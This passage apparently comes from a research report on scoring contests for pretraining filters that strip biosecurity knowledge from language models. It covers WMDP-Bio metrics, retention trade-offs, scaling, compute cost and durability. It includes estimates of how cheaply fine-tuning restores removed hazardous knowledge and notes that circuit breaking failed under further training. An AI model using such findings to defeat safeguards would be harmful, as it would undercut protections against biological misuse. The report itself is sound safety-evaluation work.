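All of these tests measure whether a model can recall or predict text, which is only part of what an attacker would need. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry part of WMDP, notes that the test does not show whether a model would help a user in conversation or could apply its knowledge to a multi-step task. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cautions that a lower WMDP score does not prove that a hazardous capability is gone.

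The tests also cover few hazards. WMDP-Bio deliberately leaves out the most sensitive knowledge and tests preliminary knowledge instead, assuming that a model without the preliminary knowledge will lack the dangerous knowledge too. This assumption is less secure for filtering than for unlearning. A filter works on documents, so it could catch papers on the preliminary topics but miss a dangerous protocol in a different format. The model's WMDP-Bio score would fall even though the protocol was still in its training data.

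A related problem is that the material used to build the filter overlaps with the material used to build the test in *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic's experiment, and Rathi and Radford's. O'Brien and colleagues could not easily have avoided this in *Deep Ignorance*, because the makers of WMDP-Bio have not revealed which questions came from which papers. Such a filter may remove what the test covers, leave related hazards in the data, and still get an excellent score.

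To test whether a filter works beyond the examples it was built from, the organisers could give entrants labelled examples from five of the six WMDP-Bio topics and compare results on the sixth. If a filter lowers scores on the five topics but not on the sixth, it has learned to match the examples rather than to recognise hazardous content in general. WMDP-Bio has about 1,300 questions, so a single topic might have too few for a precise result. A new set of questions written by different experts would be better, especially if entrants could not see it.

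No test published in 2026 seems ready to replace WMDP-Bio for base models. *BioTIER* (2026) sorts biological knowledge into levels of risk, from harmless to catastrophic, but it tests whether a model refuses to answer, and base models are not trained to refuse. The Virology Capabilities Test, also in the biosecurity review, includes images, so a text-only model could not take all of it. The risk levels in *BioTIER* would still be a good basis for new cloze questions. With questions at each level, organisers could see whether a filter removed the dangerous knowledge and kept the harmless knowledge.

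### Which measures to report together

A comparison of hazard filters should report at least the following for each filtered model and for the unfiltered one:

- **Centered accuracy on the robust and cloze versions of WMDP-Bio.** These are the best available tests of whether the model can pick out the right answer. The full test is worth reporting only for comparison with older results.
- **Bits per byte on correct and wrong answers.** This can reveal differences between filters when the models are too small for accuracy to do so.
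- **Compute ratios on held-out text.** Organisers should calculate them separately for the forget domain, each adjacent subject and general text, because an average would hide damage to a single field.
- **Accuracy on questions that played no part in building the filter.** Without these, an entrant can win by fitting the filter to WMDP-Bio.
- **The share of text removed, by subject, with an audit of a random sample.** This costs little and helps to explain why a model lost adjacent knowledge.

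When these measures disagree, the difference can indicate what the filter removed. If accuracy on WMDP-Bio falls but the compute ratio on forget-domain text stays close to 1, the filter has probably removed the answers to the test and left most of the subject. If the ratio falls but accuracy does not, the filter may have removed one kind of writing, such as research papers, while the same facts remained elsewhere in the corpus.

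## How can removal and retained capability be combined into a ranking?

A filter that removes more hazardous knowledge usually removes more harmless knowledge too, so a ranking needs a rule for weighing one against the other. Any such rule depends on a judgement about how much ordinary biology is worth losing. The most practical rule is probably to set a maximum loss for each neighbouring subject, and to rank the filters that stay within those limits by how much hazardous knowledge they remove.

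### How a general average hides damage

MMLU has 57 subjects, and Rathi and Radford used six of them as a medical test: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, professional medicine, medical genetics and virology. Suppose a model scores 45% on every subject, and filtering lowers its score on these six to 25%, the level expected from guessing. If every subject counts equally, the overall score falls by 6 × 20 / 57, or 2.1 points. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained differed by about that much, probably by chance. A filter could therefore remove all the medical knowledge MMLU tests without clearly changing the overall score.

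Retention needs separate scores for at least three layers.

| Layer | Tests that studies have used |
|---|---|
| General capability | 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, common sense and reading (O'Brien and colleagues); MMLU subjects outside biology and medicine, everyday instructions (Rathi and Radford); loss on articles about culture, geography and history (*Beyond Data Filtering*) |
| Adjacent knowledge | MMLU's high-school and college biology (O'Brien and colleagues); MMLU biology and loss on biology papers (Rathi and Radford); loss on articles about medicine, chemistry and earth science (*Beyond Data Filtering*) |
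| Forms of text and groups of people lost as a side effect | Deleted documents counted by source (O'Brien and colleagues) |

The choice of layer can reverse a ranking. The strict filter in *Beyond Data Filtering* looks better than the weak one when judged on general knowledge alone, but it reduced the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science far more.

Different people may assign the same subject to different layers. Rathi and Radford include virology in the forget domain, O'Brien and colleagues leave it out of both of their MMLU scores, and a vaccine developer would want to keep most of it. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering one domain can have large unintended effects on another, so the general layer should include subjects that nobody expects filtering to harm.

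Finding "no significant change" on these tests is weak evidence of retention, because a noisy test often misses a real change. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* instead uses an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the change is smaller than a stated margin, in this case 0.02 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats, but raised the loss on viral proteins by roughly 0.4 nats in models with 650 million parameters.

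That is a good standard for a contest to copy, provided the contest fixes two weaknesses in the test. The test allowed for variation between proteins but not between training runs, and it used one sample of 3,000 sequences from all non-viral life. Serious damage to a small family of proteins would hardly change the result on such a sample, just as a loss of virology knowledge hardly changes an MMLU score.

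### What capability tests leave out

Some losses do not correspond to any exam subject. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues built deleted far more documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, than their two-stage filter did. Most of the StackExchange deletions they looked at were probably mistakes. Such deletions might give a model less practice at technical troubleshooting, which none of the study's general tests covers.

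A filter can also exclude particular groups of people, even if its designers only wanted good data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the filter behind DataComp's image-text dataset. The filter uses CLIP to score how well each caption matches its picture and keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs. The researchers applied it to the benchmark's smallest pool, 12.8 million pairs, and compared pass rates, the share of each group's data that the filter keeps.

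English captions made up 35.5% of a sample, and 48% of them passed the filter. At an overall pass rate of 30%, English's share would rise to about 57%. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Among pictures with a single face, software labelled 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this pattern, in which a group that is already scarce in the pool loses a larger share of its data, "exclusion amplification".

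Not every result follows that pattern. When the researchers grouped faces by race, the pictures grouped as Black had the highest pass rate, although most of the pictures were of people grouped as White. Software guessed the labels, and it makes more mistakes with some groups than others. Some groups' pictures may also come from websites with less accurate captions. The audit involved no training, so it shows what the filter excluded but not how much worse a model would become. Still, these limitations are unlikely to account for the language result, since CLIP itself had learned from English captions.

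Quality filters for text seem to have similar biases. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3's quality filter favoured writing from wealthier, urban and larger schools.

A hazard filter could plausibly do the same by region. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist includes *Aedes albopictus*, a mosquito that spreads dengue, so a public-health page from a country with dengue may be more likely to contain the two listed terms needed to trigger deletion. This is untested, because the researchers counted deletions by source but not by region. Organisers could calculate pass rates by language, region and type of website without training anything. They could then use low pass rates to choose extra capability tests, though a low pass rate alone would not prove harm.

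### The Pareto frontier

One filter dominates another if it does at least as well on both removal and retention, and better on at least one. The filters that no other filter dominates form the Pareto frontier. Switching from one filter on the frontier to another always gives up some removal or some retention.

The filter combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tested show how easily a frontier can change. The table gives average accuracy in percent, where lower is better for WMDP-Bio and higher is better for the general tests.

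| Pretraining / annealing filter | WMDP-Bio | Four general tests | The same without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 39.66 | 56.05 | 59.04 |
| Blocklist / blocklist | 29.90 | 55.53 | 58.28 |
| Blocklist / two-stage | 30.38 | 57.88 | 59.16 |
| Two-stage / two-stage | 30.50 | 57.37 | 59.22 |
| Two-stage / blocklist | 30.97 | 56.22 | 58.68 |

With all four general tests included, only the Strong Filter (blocklist in both stages) and the Weak Filter (blocklist, then two-stage) are on the frontier. The Weak Filter dominates all the remaining options, including no filter. Without LAMBADA, whose scores varied widely for unrelated reasons, the two-stage filter also reaches the frontier, by 0.06 points. Organisers should therefore call a filter dominated only when the gap exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

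Each row of that table is a single point, but a threshold sweep like Rathi and Radford's produces a curve, because lowering the threshold increases removal and reduces retention. Without a curve, it can be hard to tell whether a filter has a better classifier or just a stricter threshold.

*Beyond Data Filtering* plots a different kind of curve, which joins the checkpoints of one training run. This curve needs no extra training, but it only shows how the trade-off changes during that run, not what it would be at other thresholds. A contest should not put both kinds of curve on the same chart.

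### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Removal, *R*, is the percentage of the unfiltered model's centered accuracy on hazardous questions that the filter eliminates. Retention, *K*, is the percentage of its centered accuracy on adjacent questions that survives. A weighted sum combines them as

score = (1 − *w*) × *R* + *w* × *K*,

where *w* is the weight given to retention.

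| Filter | *R* | *K* | Score, *w* = 0.2 | Score, *w* = 0.5 | Score, *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90 | 70 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Medium | 75 | 88 | 77.6 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| Narrow | 50 | 97 | 59.4 | 73.5 | 87.6 |
| Deletes all biology | 100 | 0 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Deletes nothing | 0 | 100 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |

Among the three real contenders, Broad ranks first if *w* is below about 0.45, Medium if it is between about 0.45 and 0.74, and Narrow if it is higher. No experiment can determine the right weight, because it depends on how a developer values vaccine research against a reduced risk of misuse.

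A worse problem is that a weighted sum lets an excellent result on one measure offset a complete failure on the other, so an entrant could do well with a useless filter. The last two rows show that deleting all biology beats both Medium and Narrow at *w* = 0.2, and deleting nothing beats Broad at *w* = 0.8.

### Other scoring rules

A limit on capability loss avoids that problem. The organisers decide how much adjacent knowledge a model may lose through filtering, and the filter with the most removal within that limit wins. In the invented example, Narrow wins with a limit of 5%, Medium with 15% and Broad with 30%. The limit is still a value judgement, but a developer can understand it and choose the ranking that fits their needs.

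Entrants would tune their thresholds to use up the whole allowance for lost capability, and some would stay within it by luck. They could also concentrate the loss in one subject, such as immunology, while keeping the average acceptable. Separate limits for each adjacent subject would prevent this, and an equivalence test would require entrants to show that their losses are within the limits.

Organisers can plot removal against the loss of adjacent knowledge and rank entries by the area under the curve, which rewards a classifier that works well over a range of thresholds. This is fairer to entrants who chose their threshold badly, but every entry needs several training runs, and part of the score may come from settings that no developer would use. Counting only the area where losses are below, say, 10% would help exclude those settings. An entrant might also combine several unrelated filters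 into one curve, each tuned for one part of the range. The rules could prevent this by requiring each stricter setting to delete everything that the looser settings delete.

Another option is to compare removal when every filter deletes the same share of tokens. This rewards precise targeting and is easy to enforce, but it doesn't account for which harmless text is deleted. The right share is also hard to guess. The filters of O'Brien and colleagues deleted about 1% to 8% of pretraining documents. If the required share were 8%, an entrant whose precise filter deleted only 1% would have to find another 7% to delete. Spam would be the obvious choice, and deleting it would improve the model's general capability because the filter would also be acting as a quality filter.

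All of these rules also need to account for uneven removal. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, one filter deleted every viral protein from the training data of a 3-billion-parameter model. The correlation between the model's predictions about mutations and laboratory rankings fell by 0.124 on average across viral tests, but by 0.342 for retroviruses and only 0.018 for the influenza family. A filter could rank first on average removal and still leave capability on the most worrying topic almost unchanged, so the ranking should show each filter's average beside its result for the topic where it removed the least capability.

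### Which control filters to run

Besides the unfiltered model, three controls would help to explain a filter's score.

**Random deletion** removes as much text as the filter does, but without regard to content. It shows how much of a change comes from having fewer distinct documents, and several runs would give an estimate of chance variation. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measures the benefit of its own data filter against a random control. The filter's advantage hardly changed when the researchers dropped test questions that overlapped with the training text, moving from 2.05 to 2.10 percentage points in one comparison and from 2.86 to 2.88 in another. The models O'Brien and colleagues released do not include a random-deletion control.

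A hazard filter deletes mostly scientific text, while random deletion removes mostly ordinary web pages, so a stricter control would delete random documents in the same subject proportions as the filter. If deleting biology papers at random achieved two-thirds of a filter's removal, only the remaining third would be due to the classifier.

Comparing a complicated classifier with a plain blocklist shows whether the classifier is worth using. This is a demanding control because the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed about as much proxy knowledge as the two-stage filter.

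**A reference filter** stays the same in every round of the contest. If its score changes when organisers update the pool or the recipe, the update caused the change, and they can interpret the other scores accordingly. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter is a natural candidate because its code is public.

### The side effects of a constant token budget

When the token budget is fixed, other text has to replace what a filter deletes, and new documents can fill the gap if the pool is large enough. A filter that deletes 5% of the text makes room for 5.3% more of everything it keeps, while one that deletes 20% makes room for 25% more. The filter that deletes more therefore gets a larger boost on general tests.

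This helped the filtered models in *Beyond Data Filtering* on general topics, and it may also explain a result for proteins. Filtering out viral sequences slightly improved the larger models' ability to predict which parts of a non-viral protein touch when it folds, by 0.73 percentage points at 650 million parameters and 0.60 at 3 billion.

Repeating the remaining text to replace what a filter deletes causes a different distortion. If the documents that the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist deleted were of average length, they made up about 42 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, and the model had to be trained again on that much other text. This amount of repetition is unlikely to matter much, but a filter that deleted half of a small pool would require training on the rest twice.

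The choice of replacement text can favour one filter. During annealing, O'Brien and colleagues filled the Weak Filter's gaps with scientific documents that the Strong Filter deletes, so the Strong Filter's model could not receive them. Part of the Weak Filter's 1.6-point lead on MMLU might come from this extra scientific text.

Organisers should draw all replacements at random from the pool and run each entrant's filter on them too. They could also test the filtered model once it has trained on as much of the kept text as the unfiltered model did in its full run. Testing a saved checkpoint would give a rough answer without another training run, though a model stopped early usually does slightly worse than one whose training was planned to end there.

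### The quality filter acts first

A quality filter has usually discarded most of the pool before the hazard filter runs. *DataComp-LM* keeps only the top 10% of its cleaned documents. Suppose 0.1% of the cleaned documents are hazardous papers, and the quality filter keeps 30% of those papers because they are well written. Their share then triples to 0.3%. Each document the hazard filter misses makes up a larger part of the training text, so a filter with modest recall will look worse than it would have on the raw pool.

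A quality filter that prefers simple explanations might discard research papers. Even a model trained without a hazard filter would then know little about the forget domain, a problem Rathi and Radford had with the general FineWeb collection. As a result, all hazard filters would appear equally ineffective.

The threshold alone can have the same effect. When *DataComp-LM* loosened its quality filter from the top 10% of documents to the top 20%, a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 29.2% to 24.2%, which is no better than guessing. A hazard filter tested on the second dataset would have had no knowledge to remove that MMLU could measure.

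The order of the hazard and quality filters matters whenever the quality filter keeps a fixed percentage of pages. If the hazard filter runs first and deletes well-written science, the quality filter replaces it with pages it would otherwise have rejected. Each entrant's model would then be trained on a different selection of harmless text. Organisers can avoid this by running one quality filter on the pool before entrants receive it.

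The ranking would apply only to that quality filter. To check whether the order holds, organisers could retest the best few entries on text from a second quality filter that keeps a different amount of science. If the order changes, they should publish both rankings, since developers use different quality filters and need the ranking based on data most like their own.

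## How large must the test models be, and what would that cost?

A contest that tests models with multiple-choice questions probably needs models of about 7 billion parameters trained on several hundred billion tokens. Loss gives a usable signal in models a tenth that size or smaller, which makes a first round affordable. But nobody seems to have checked whether small models rank hazard filters in the same order as large ones, so a round with small models can eliminate some filters but can't determine which is best.

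### Small models are too close to guessing

In Li and colleagues' results for DataComp-LM, models with 412 million to 2.8 billion parameters score near the guessing level of 25% on MMLU at the standard training lengths. At the 7B-1x scale, only some datasets, such as DCLM-Baseline, raise accuracy clearly above that level. A hazard test in the same multiple-choice format would probably show little at the smaller scales, and would not always show much at 7B-1x.

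The unfiltered model must score well above chance for a benchmark to distinguish between filters. Suppose that, on the 868-question version of WMDP-Bio, one filter removes all of the model's advantage over guessing and another removes 60% of it. If the unfiltered model scores 30%, the filtered models should score 25% and 27%. With this many questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so the better filter could easily appear worse. If the unfiltered model scores 43%, the filtered models should score 25% and about 32%, a gap of more than three standard errors. Comparing the models question by question would make both comparisons somewhat more precise, but the first would still be unreliable.

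O'Brien and colleagues reached 43% on this version by training on 550 billion tokens, twice DataComp-LM's largest budget.

The model size needed also depends on the subject. Rathi and Radford got a clear multiple-choice result on medicine from models with 1.8 billion parameters. Their smaller models, even the unfiltered ones, were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect. Medicine is a common subject on the web, and a model of the same size would probably learn much less about the narrower topics in WMDP-Bio.

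### What loss can and cannot show

Loss doesn't have this floor. Rathi and Radford could therefore compare filters in models with as few as 61 million parameters, and Roland and colleagues started at 50 million.

Loss in a very small model mostly reflects general language. Roland and colleagues suggest that when a small model gets better at predicting specialised text, most of the improvement comes from grammar and common phrasing, which a filter can't remove because the model can learn them just as well from other subjects. Learning about the subject itself accounts for much of the improvement only in larger models. If this is right, good and bad hazard filters will look more alike in small models than they really are, and the remaining difference may mostly reflect vocabulary.

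Loss also doesn't directly measure whether a model can still answer questions. Roland and colleagues consider it a strong predictor of task performance but acknowledge that it may not be a complete one. Small models are probably best used to discard filters that barely change the loss on hazardous text. Filters that raise the loss still need to be tested by questioning a larger model trained on the filtered data.

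### Filtering has more effect on larger models

Both groups found that filtering works better as models grow. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford measured slowdowns on medicine of about 7,000-fold for token removal and 30-fold for document filtering. Both figures were lower in smaller models.

They also describe this in terms of scaling curves, and a little algebra shows why the slowdown keeps growing. Suppose that the loss on medical text falls with training compute *C* as

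- *L* = *A* × *C*^(−α) without a filter;
- *L* = *B* × *C*^(−β) with one.

Filtering makes the curve flatter, so β is smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (*B*/*A*)^(1/α) × *C*^(1 − β/α).

If β is half of α, for example, the slowdown grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute makes it ten times larger. The formula holds only if both curves keep their shape, which becomes less certain the further they are extended.

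Roland and colleagues tested a wider range of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At each size they trained one model on everything and another on general text and virology, leaving out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind on the missing subjects, while their results on general text and virology stayed about the same. The amount of specialised text also grew, because it was always 1% as large as the general text. The trend therefore combines the effects of bigger models and more training data.

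This is encouraging for developers, since a filter that seems only modestly effective on a small model may do much better on a large one. A contest on small models will therefore tend to understate what filters can do. Neither experiment used models close to the size of the leading ones, and Roland and colleagues say they have not verified that the trend continues at that scale.

### A growing effect does not fix the order

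The ranking of two filters can reverse with scale even if both become more effective. In this invented example, the slowdown from filter A starts at 5 and grows with the square root of compute, while the slowdown from filter B starts at 10 and grows with the fourth root. The compute figures come from DataComp-LM.

| Scale | Compute, relative to 400M-1x | Slowdown, filter A | Slowdown, filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
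| 400M-1x | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1B-1x | 12 | 17 | 19 |
| 7B-1x | 285 | 84 | 41 |

Filter B is ahead at both small scales but far behind at the large one. Its lead shrinks between the two small scales, which is a warning sign. Organisers should therefore compare how quickly each filter's effect grows with model size, as well as its result at one size. This comparison needs at least three sizes to be at all reliable.

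Rathi and Radford come closest to directly testing whether filters rank the same way at different model sizes. They found that token filtering beat document filtering at every size they tried. This is reassuring, but the test was not very demanding, because the two approaches ended up more than a factor of 200 apart and a contest would have to separate filters that are much closer. Roland and colleagues used a single filter with complete labels, so their results can't be used to compare filters. The *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic experiments each compared several filters, but did not repeat the comparison across model sizes. DataComp-LM found strong correlations between scales, but only for quality filters and general capability.

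### When more compute reverses a ranking

The ranking of quality filters changes when training gets longer. For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto took a sample of about 670 million tokens from DataComp-LM's raw pool and made five filtered versions. The loosest kept 50% of the tokens, and the strictest, the full DCLM-Baseline procedure, kept 2%. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the same text many times, until they could see which version gave the best results.

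With little compute, the unfiltered sample was the worst choice. In models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually overtook all five filtered versions, and it did so sooner in larger models. In a model with 15 million parameters, it still trailed the versions made with the four looser filters after 100 billion tokens of training and showed no sign of catching up. Testing only tiny models, however long they were trained, would therefore have led to the wrong choice of dataset for a developer with plenty of compute.

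The researchers estimate that DataComp-LM's whole unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 90 million times the compute of DataComp-LM's largest standard run, so this reversal won't affect any contest soon.

It should also matter less for hazard filters. A strict quality filter eventually does worse because the model runs out of new text. A hazard filter deletes perhaps 1% to 8% of the documents, so any two hazard filters leave nearly the same amount of training text.

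More worryingly, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that adding web pages with their words shuffled into random order made the smallest model worse but eventually improved models with 330 million parameters. The largest amount of shuffled text may be an exception, because training stopped too early to tell. The researchers think the larger models could still learn which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris". A large model might similarly learn something from the scraps of hazardous text that a careless filter leaves behind, even if a small model learns nothing from them. If so, testing filters only on small models would make careless filters look better than they are.

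Repeating the training data could have a similar effect. A model trained on ten passes through the corpus also trains ten times on every document the filter missed. DataComp-LM's standard runs are too short to show this, so a contest should include at least one longer run with repeated text.

### When the learning rate reverses a ranking

A fixed recipe includes a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, showed that the learning rate can change which dataset performs better. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a DataComp-LM dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original gave better results at one common learning rate, both in loss and on five tests, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate. They used three random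 seeds for each, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A simplified picture of one training step explains how this can happen. If the learning rate is η, the change in the model's loss on the test text is roughly

change = −η*a* + (η²/2)*b*.

Here *a* measures how well the training data pushes the model in the direction that helps on the test, and *b* measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose dataset X has *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, and dataset Y has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1. With η = 0.01, X lowers the loss by 0.0098 and Y by about 0.0080, so X is better. With η = 0.2, X lowers it by 0.12 and Y by 0.14, so Y is better.

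Developers normally tune the learning rate for the data they have chosen. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the goal of a contest should be to find the dataset that does best after tuning. They ranked 23 datasets, which differed in their sources, quality filters and removal of duplicates, using the 125-million-parameter model and then a tuned model of one billion parameters. The two rankings disagreed badly when the small model used the usual learning rate. When they cut that rate to a tiny fraction of the usual one, the rank correlation rose above 0.95.

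Li and colleagues had found that DataComp-LM's datasets stayed in largely the same order when they changed the learning rate. The two findings are compatible, because a change of settings can reverse the order of datasets with similar scores while preserving larger differences. Hazard filters will often score close together, but they also produce nearly identical datasets, which should suit nearly the same learning rate. The risk of a reversal is therefore probably smaller for them than for the datasets in this study. Repeating a few of the small runs at a second learning rate would test this and cost little.

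The tiny learning rate is a doubtful solution for hazard filters. A model trained this way learns very little, and according to Wang and colleagues, the dataset ranking it produces mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text. The ranking could therefore show which filter leaves the most virology-like writing in the corpus, but it is weak evidence of which facts a properly trained model would learn. The study also ranked datasets by general performance, so it is unclear whether the method works for a narrow subject.

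### Counting the hours

DataComp-LM lists 240 H100-hours for a run at 1B-1x and 3,700 at 7B-1x. Scaling its 7B-2x figure up to the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used gives about 14,500 H100-hours per run. A filter with an adjustable threshold needs several runs, say five, to show its trade-off between removal and retention.

| Test of one filter | Runs | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
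| Five thresholds at 1B-1x | 5 | 1,200 |
| Five thresholds at 1B-1x, three repeats | 15 | 3,600 |
| Five thresholds at 7B-1x | 5 | 18,500 |
| Five thresholds at 7B-1x, three repeats | 15 | 55,500 |
| Five thresholds at 7B with 550B tokens, three repeats | 15 | 218,000 |

At an assumed $3 per H100-hour, the first row costs $3,600, the fourth about $167,000 and the last about $650,000. On a cluster of 80 H100s, those three would take 15 hours, 29 days and nearly four months. These figures exclude the unfiltered baseline, which all entrants can share.

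The table leaves out the computing time needed to run the filter. O'Brien and colleagues reserved 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 H100-hours, to filter their training data. Much of that capacity probably sat idle, since the word search runs on ordinary processors and the classifier needed less than 1% of the training compute. Still, an entrant with a slow classifier could easily use more computing time to filter a large pool than a 240-hour training run requires. Organisers can reduce the amount of filtering by giving everyone a smaller sample that has already been through the common quality filter.

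### How many repeats?

Training the same model twice on the same data gives two slightly different scores, because the starting weights and the order of the documents are random. If the standard deviation of scores between runs is σ and each filter gets *n* runs, the difference between two filters' average scores has a standard error of σ × √(2/*n*).

Suppose σ is 1 percentage point. With one run per filter, the standard error of the gap between two filters is 1.4 points, so a gap of 2 points is weak evidence of a real difference. With three runs each, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, and a gap of 2 points starts to look real. For a gap of 1 point to be twice its standard error, each filter would need eight runs, which would take about 59,000 H100-hours for two filters at 7B-1x. Most contest organizers couldn't afford that and should declare such filters tied.

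Three runs are also too few to estimate σ well for any one filter. Organisers could instead pool the variation across all the filters, assuming it is similar for each. More runs won't fix a test with too few questions, because every run uses the same questions.

Repeat runs cost the most for large models, so researchers skip them there. Roland and colleagues did three runs at each size below 2 billion parameters and one at each size above. At 5 billion, their modular method, GRAM, did much better than expected on the subject it was supposed to keep. They attribute this to their training settings and drew a dotted line to show where they think the result should have been. They may well be right, but a leaderboard would need the result of another run instead of their estimate.

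### Cheaper designs and what they lose

The most obvious way to save compute is to filter only the last stage of training. With the schedule that O'Brien and colleagues used, one shared run of 500 billion tokens would take about 13,200 H100-hours. Each combination of filter and threshold would then require training on only the final 50 billion tokens, which would take about 1,300 hours. Testing fifteen combinations would take 33,000 hours, including the shared run, compared with 218,000 for fifteen complete runs.

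But if the shared run uses unfiltered text, the model has already learned most of what the filters are meant to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, web text alone had taught the unfiltered model nearly everything the cloze questions could detect. If the shared run uses filtered text, the contest measures only how much hazardous knowledge each filter lets back in at the end. That is useful to a developer choosing late-stage scientific text, but it doesn't test how well a filter works on web text. The repeats would also look too consistent, because all fifteen models would share the same first 500 billion tokens and any chance effects from training on them.

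A better version would use the documents that every filter keeps as the shared text. Each model would then continue training on a mixture of that text and the disputed documents its own filter kept. Roland and colleagues did something similar with 800-million-parameter models, training a base model without the sensitive subjects and then fine-tuning a separate copy on each subject. The copies came close to models trained from scratch on the corresponding filtered text, using a fifth of the compute.

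In that experiment, however, the added subjects totaled only 1% of the size of the general text, and Roland and colleagues warn that the match might fail with more. Disputed documents could easily exceed that share, since the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist alone deletes over 8%. The model would also train on all the disputed text late, when it may remember the text better than if it were spread throughout training. The design therefore needs at least one check against complete runs before anyone relies on it.

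Organisers could also raise the share of hazardous or proxy text in the pool, so that smaller models learn enough to be worth testing. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of ordinary web text had this effect in Rathi and Radford's experiments. But enriching the pool makes the test less realistic, because high precision is easier to achieve when the target text is common. A filter that does well on an enriched pool might delete far too much harmless text from a normal one.

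A two-round contest seems the most sensible compromise. The first round would test ten filters at five thresholds each at the 1B-1x scale, measuring loss and bits per byte, and would take 12,000 H100-hours. The second could take four filters at one threshold each, plus the unfiltered baseline, and train three models for each on 550 billion tokens. That would add about 218,000 hours, for a total of 230,000. Training three such models for all ten filters at all five thresholds would take nearly 2.2 million hours.

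One of the four places in the second round should go to a filter that did poorly in the first. Otherwise, nobody will find out whether a better filter was eliminated in the small-model tests. Including it also gives at least a rough test of whether results from small models rank hazard filters correctly.

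## Should the score include how easily removed knowledge can be restored?

A contest for open-weight models should report how easily removed knowledge can be restored, but separately from the main score. All the tests described so far measure a model as its developer trained it, but anyone who downloads the weights can train it further. The amount of training needed to restore the knowledge depends partly on the filter, but also on the test, the training text and the skill of the person doing the training.

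### What recovery cost measures

Recovery cost is the further training needed to bring a filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level in the forget domain. Let *S* be a test score, *M*₀ the unfiltered model, and *M*_f(*c*) the filtered model after an amount *c* of further training on a given collection of text. Then

recovery cost = the smallest *c* for which *S*(*M*_f(*c*)) ≥ *S*(*M*₀).

Researchers measure *c*, the resources needed to restore the removed knowledge, in training steps, tokens, computing operations or dollars. Any measured value is an upper limit, because a more skilful attempt might need less.

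Two filters can have equal test scores even if the knowledge one removes is easier to restore. Suppose models trained with filters A and B both score 25% on a four-option test, which is the guessing level. Filter A deleted the pages that state the tested facts but left most of the surrounding subject, while filter B deleted the whole subject. The test can't distinguish the two filters, because removing more knowledge still leaves a model scoring about 25% by guessing. But the model trained with filter A has already learned the background, so it will probably need much less text to learn the missing facts.

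Some evidence suggests that models can rank differently before and after further training. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models. But at 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to reach the unfiltered model's loss, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much.

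### Ten thousand steps for less than $100

O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted further training on the WMDP-Bio proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, so the improvement was more than tenfold.

*Deep Ignorance* does not estimate the cost of restoring removed knowledge, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* does. The original tests were four training runs that together took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The most demanding kind of run therefore used close to 10 H200-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour. The paper concludes that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who has suitable text and knows how to train a language model.

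Both statements can be true because they compare the same training with different things. Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with a few hundred. But the 305 million tokens involved are only about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to pretrain the models, and 10 H200-hours is far fewer than the roughly 14,500 H100-hours that one such pretraining run would take. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that someone who can run 100 steps can easily run a few thousand more.

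The two papers also describe the end of the test differently. *Deep Ignorance* describes its models as resisting for up to 10,000 steps, while the later paper treats 10,000 steps as the amount needed to restore the lost performance. The $50 is therefore best understood as the cost of the whole test, and full recovery might cost somewhat more or less.

O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining good text to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. They note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. Text that teaches actual weapons knowledge could require much more expertise to assemble. This is plausible, but the $200,000 includes test questions that an attacker wouldn't need, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent assembling the text affects the result.

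Durability also matters when nobody intends harm, because companies routinely train open models on their own documents, which can weaken a safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that had matched filtering in the initial tests, quickly stopped working. A contest could easily copy this test, since it needs no hazardous text.

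### Four filters on protein models

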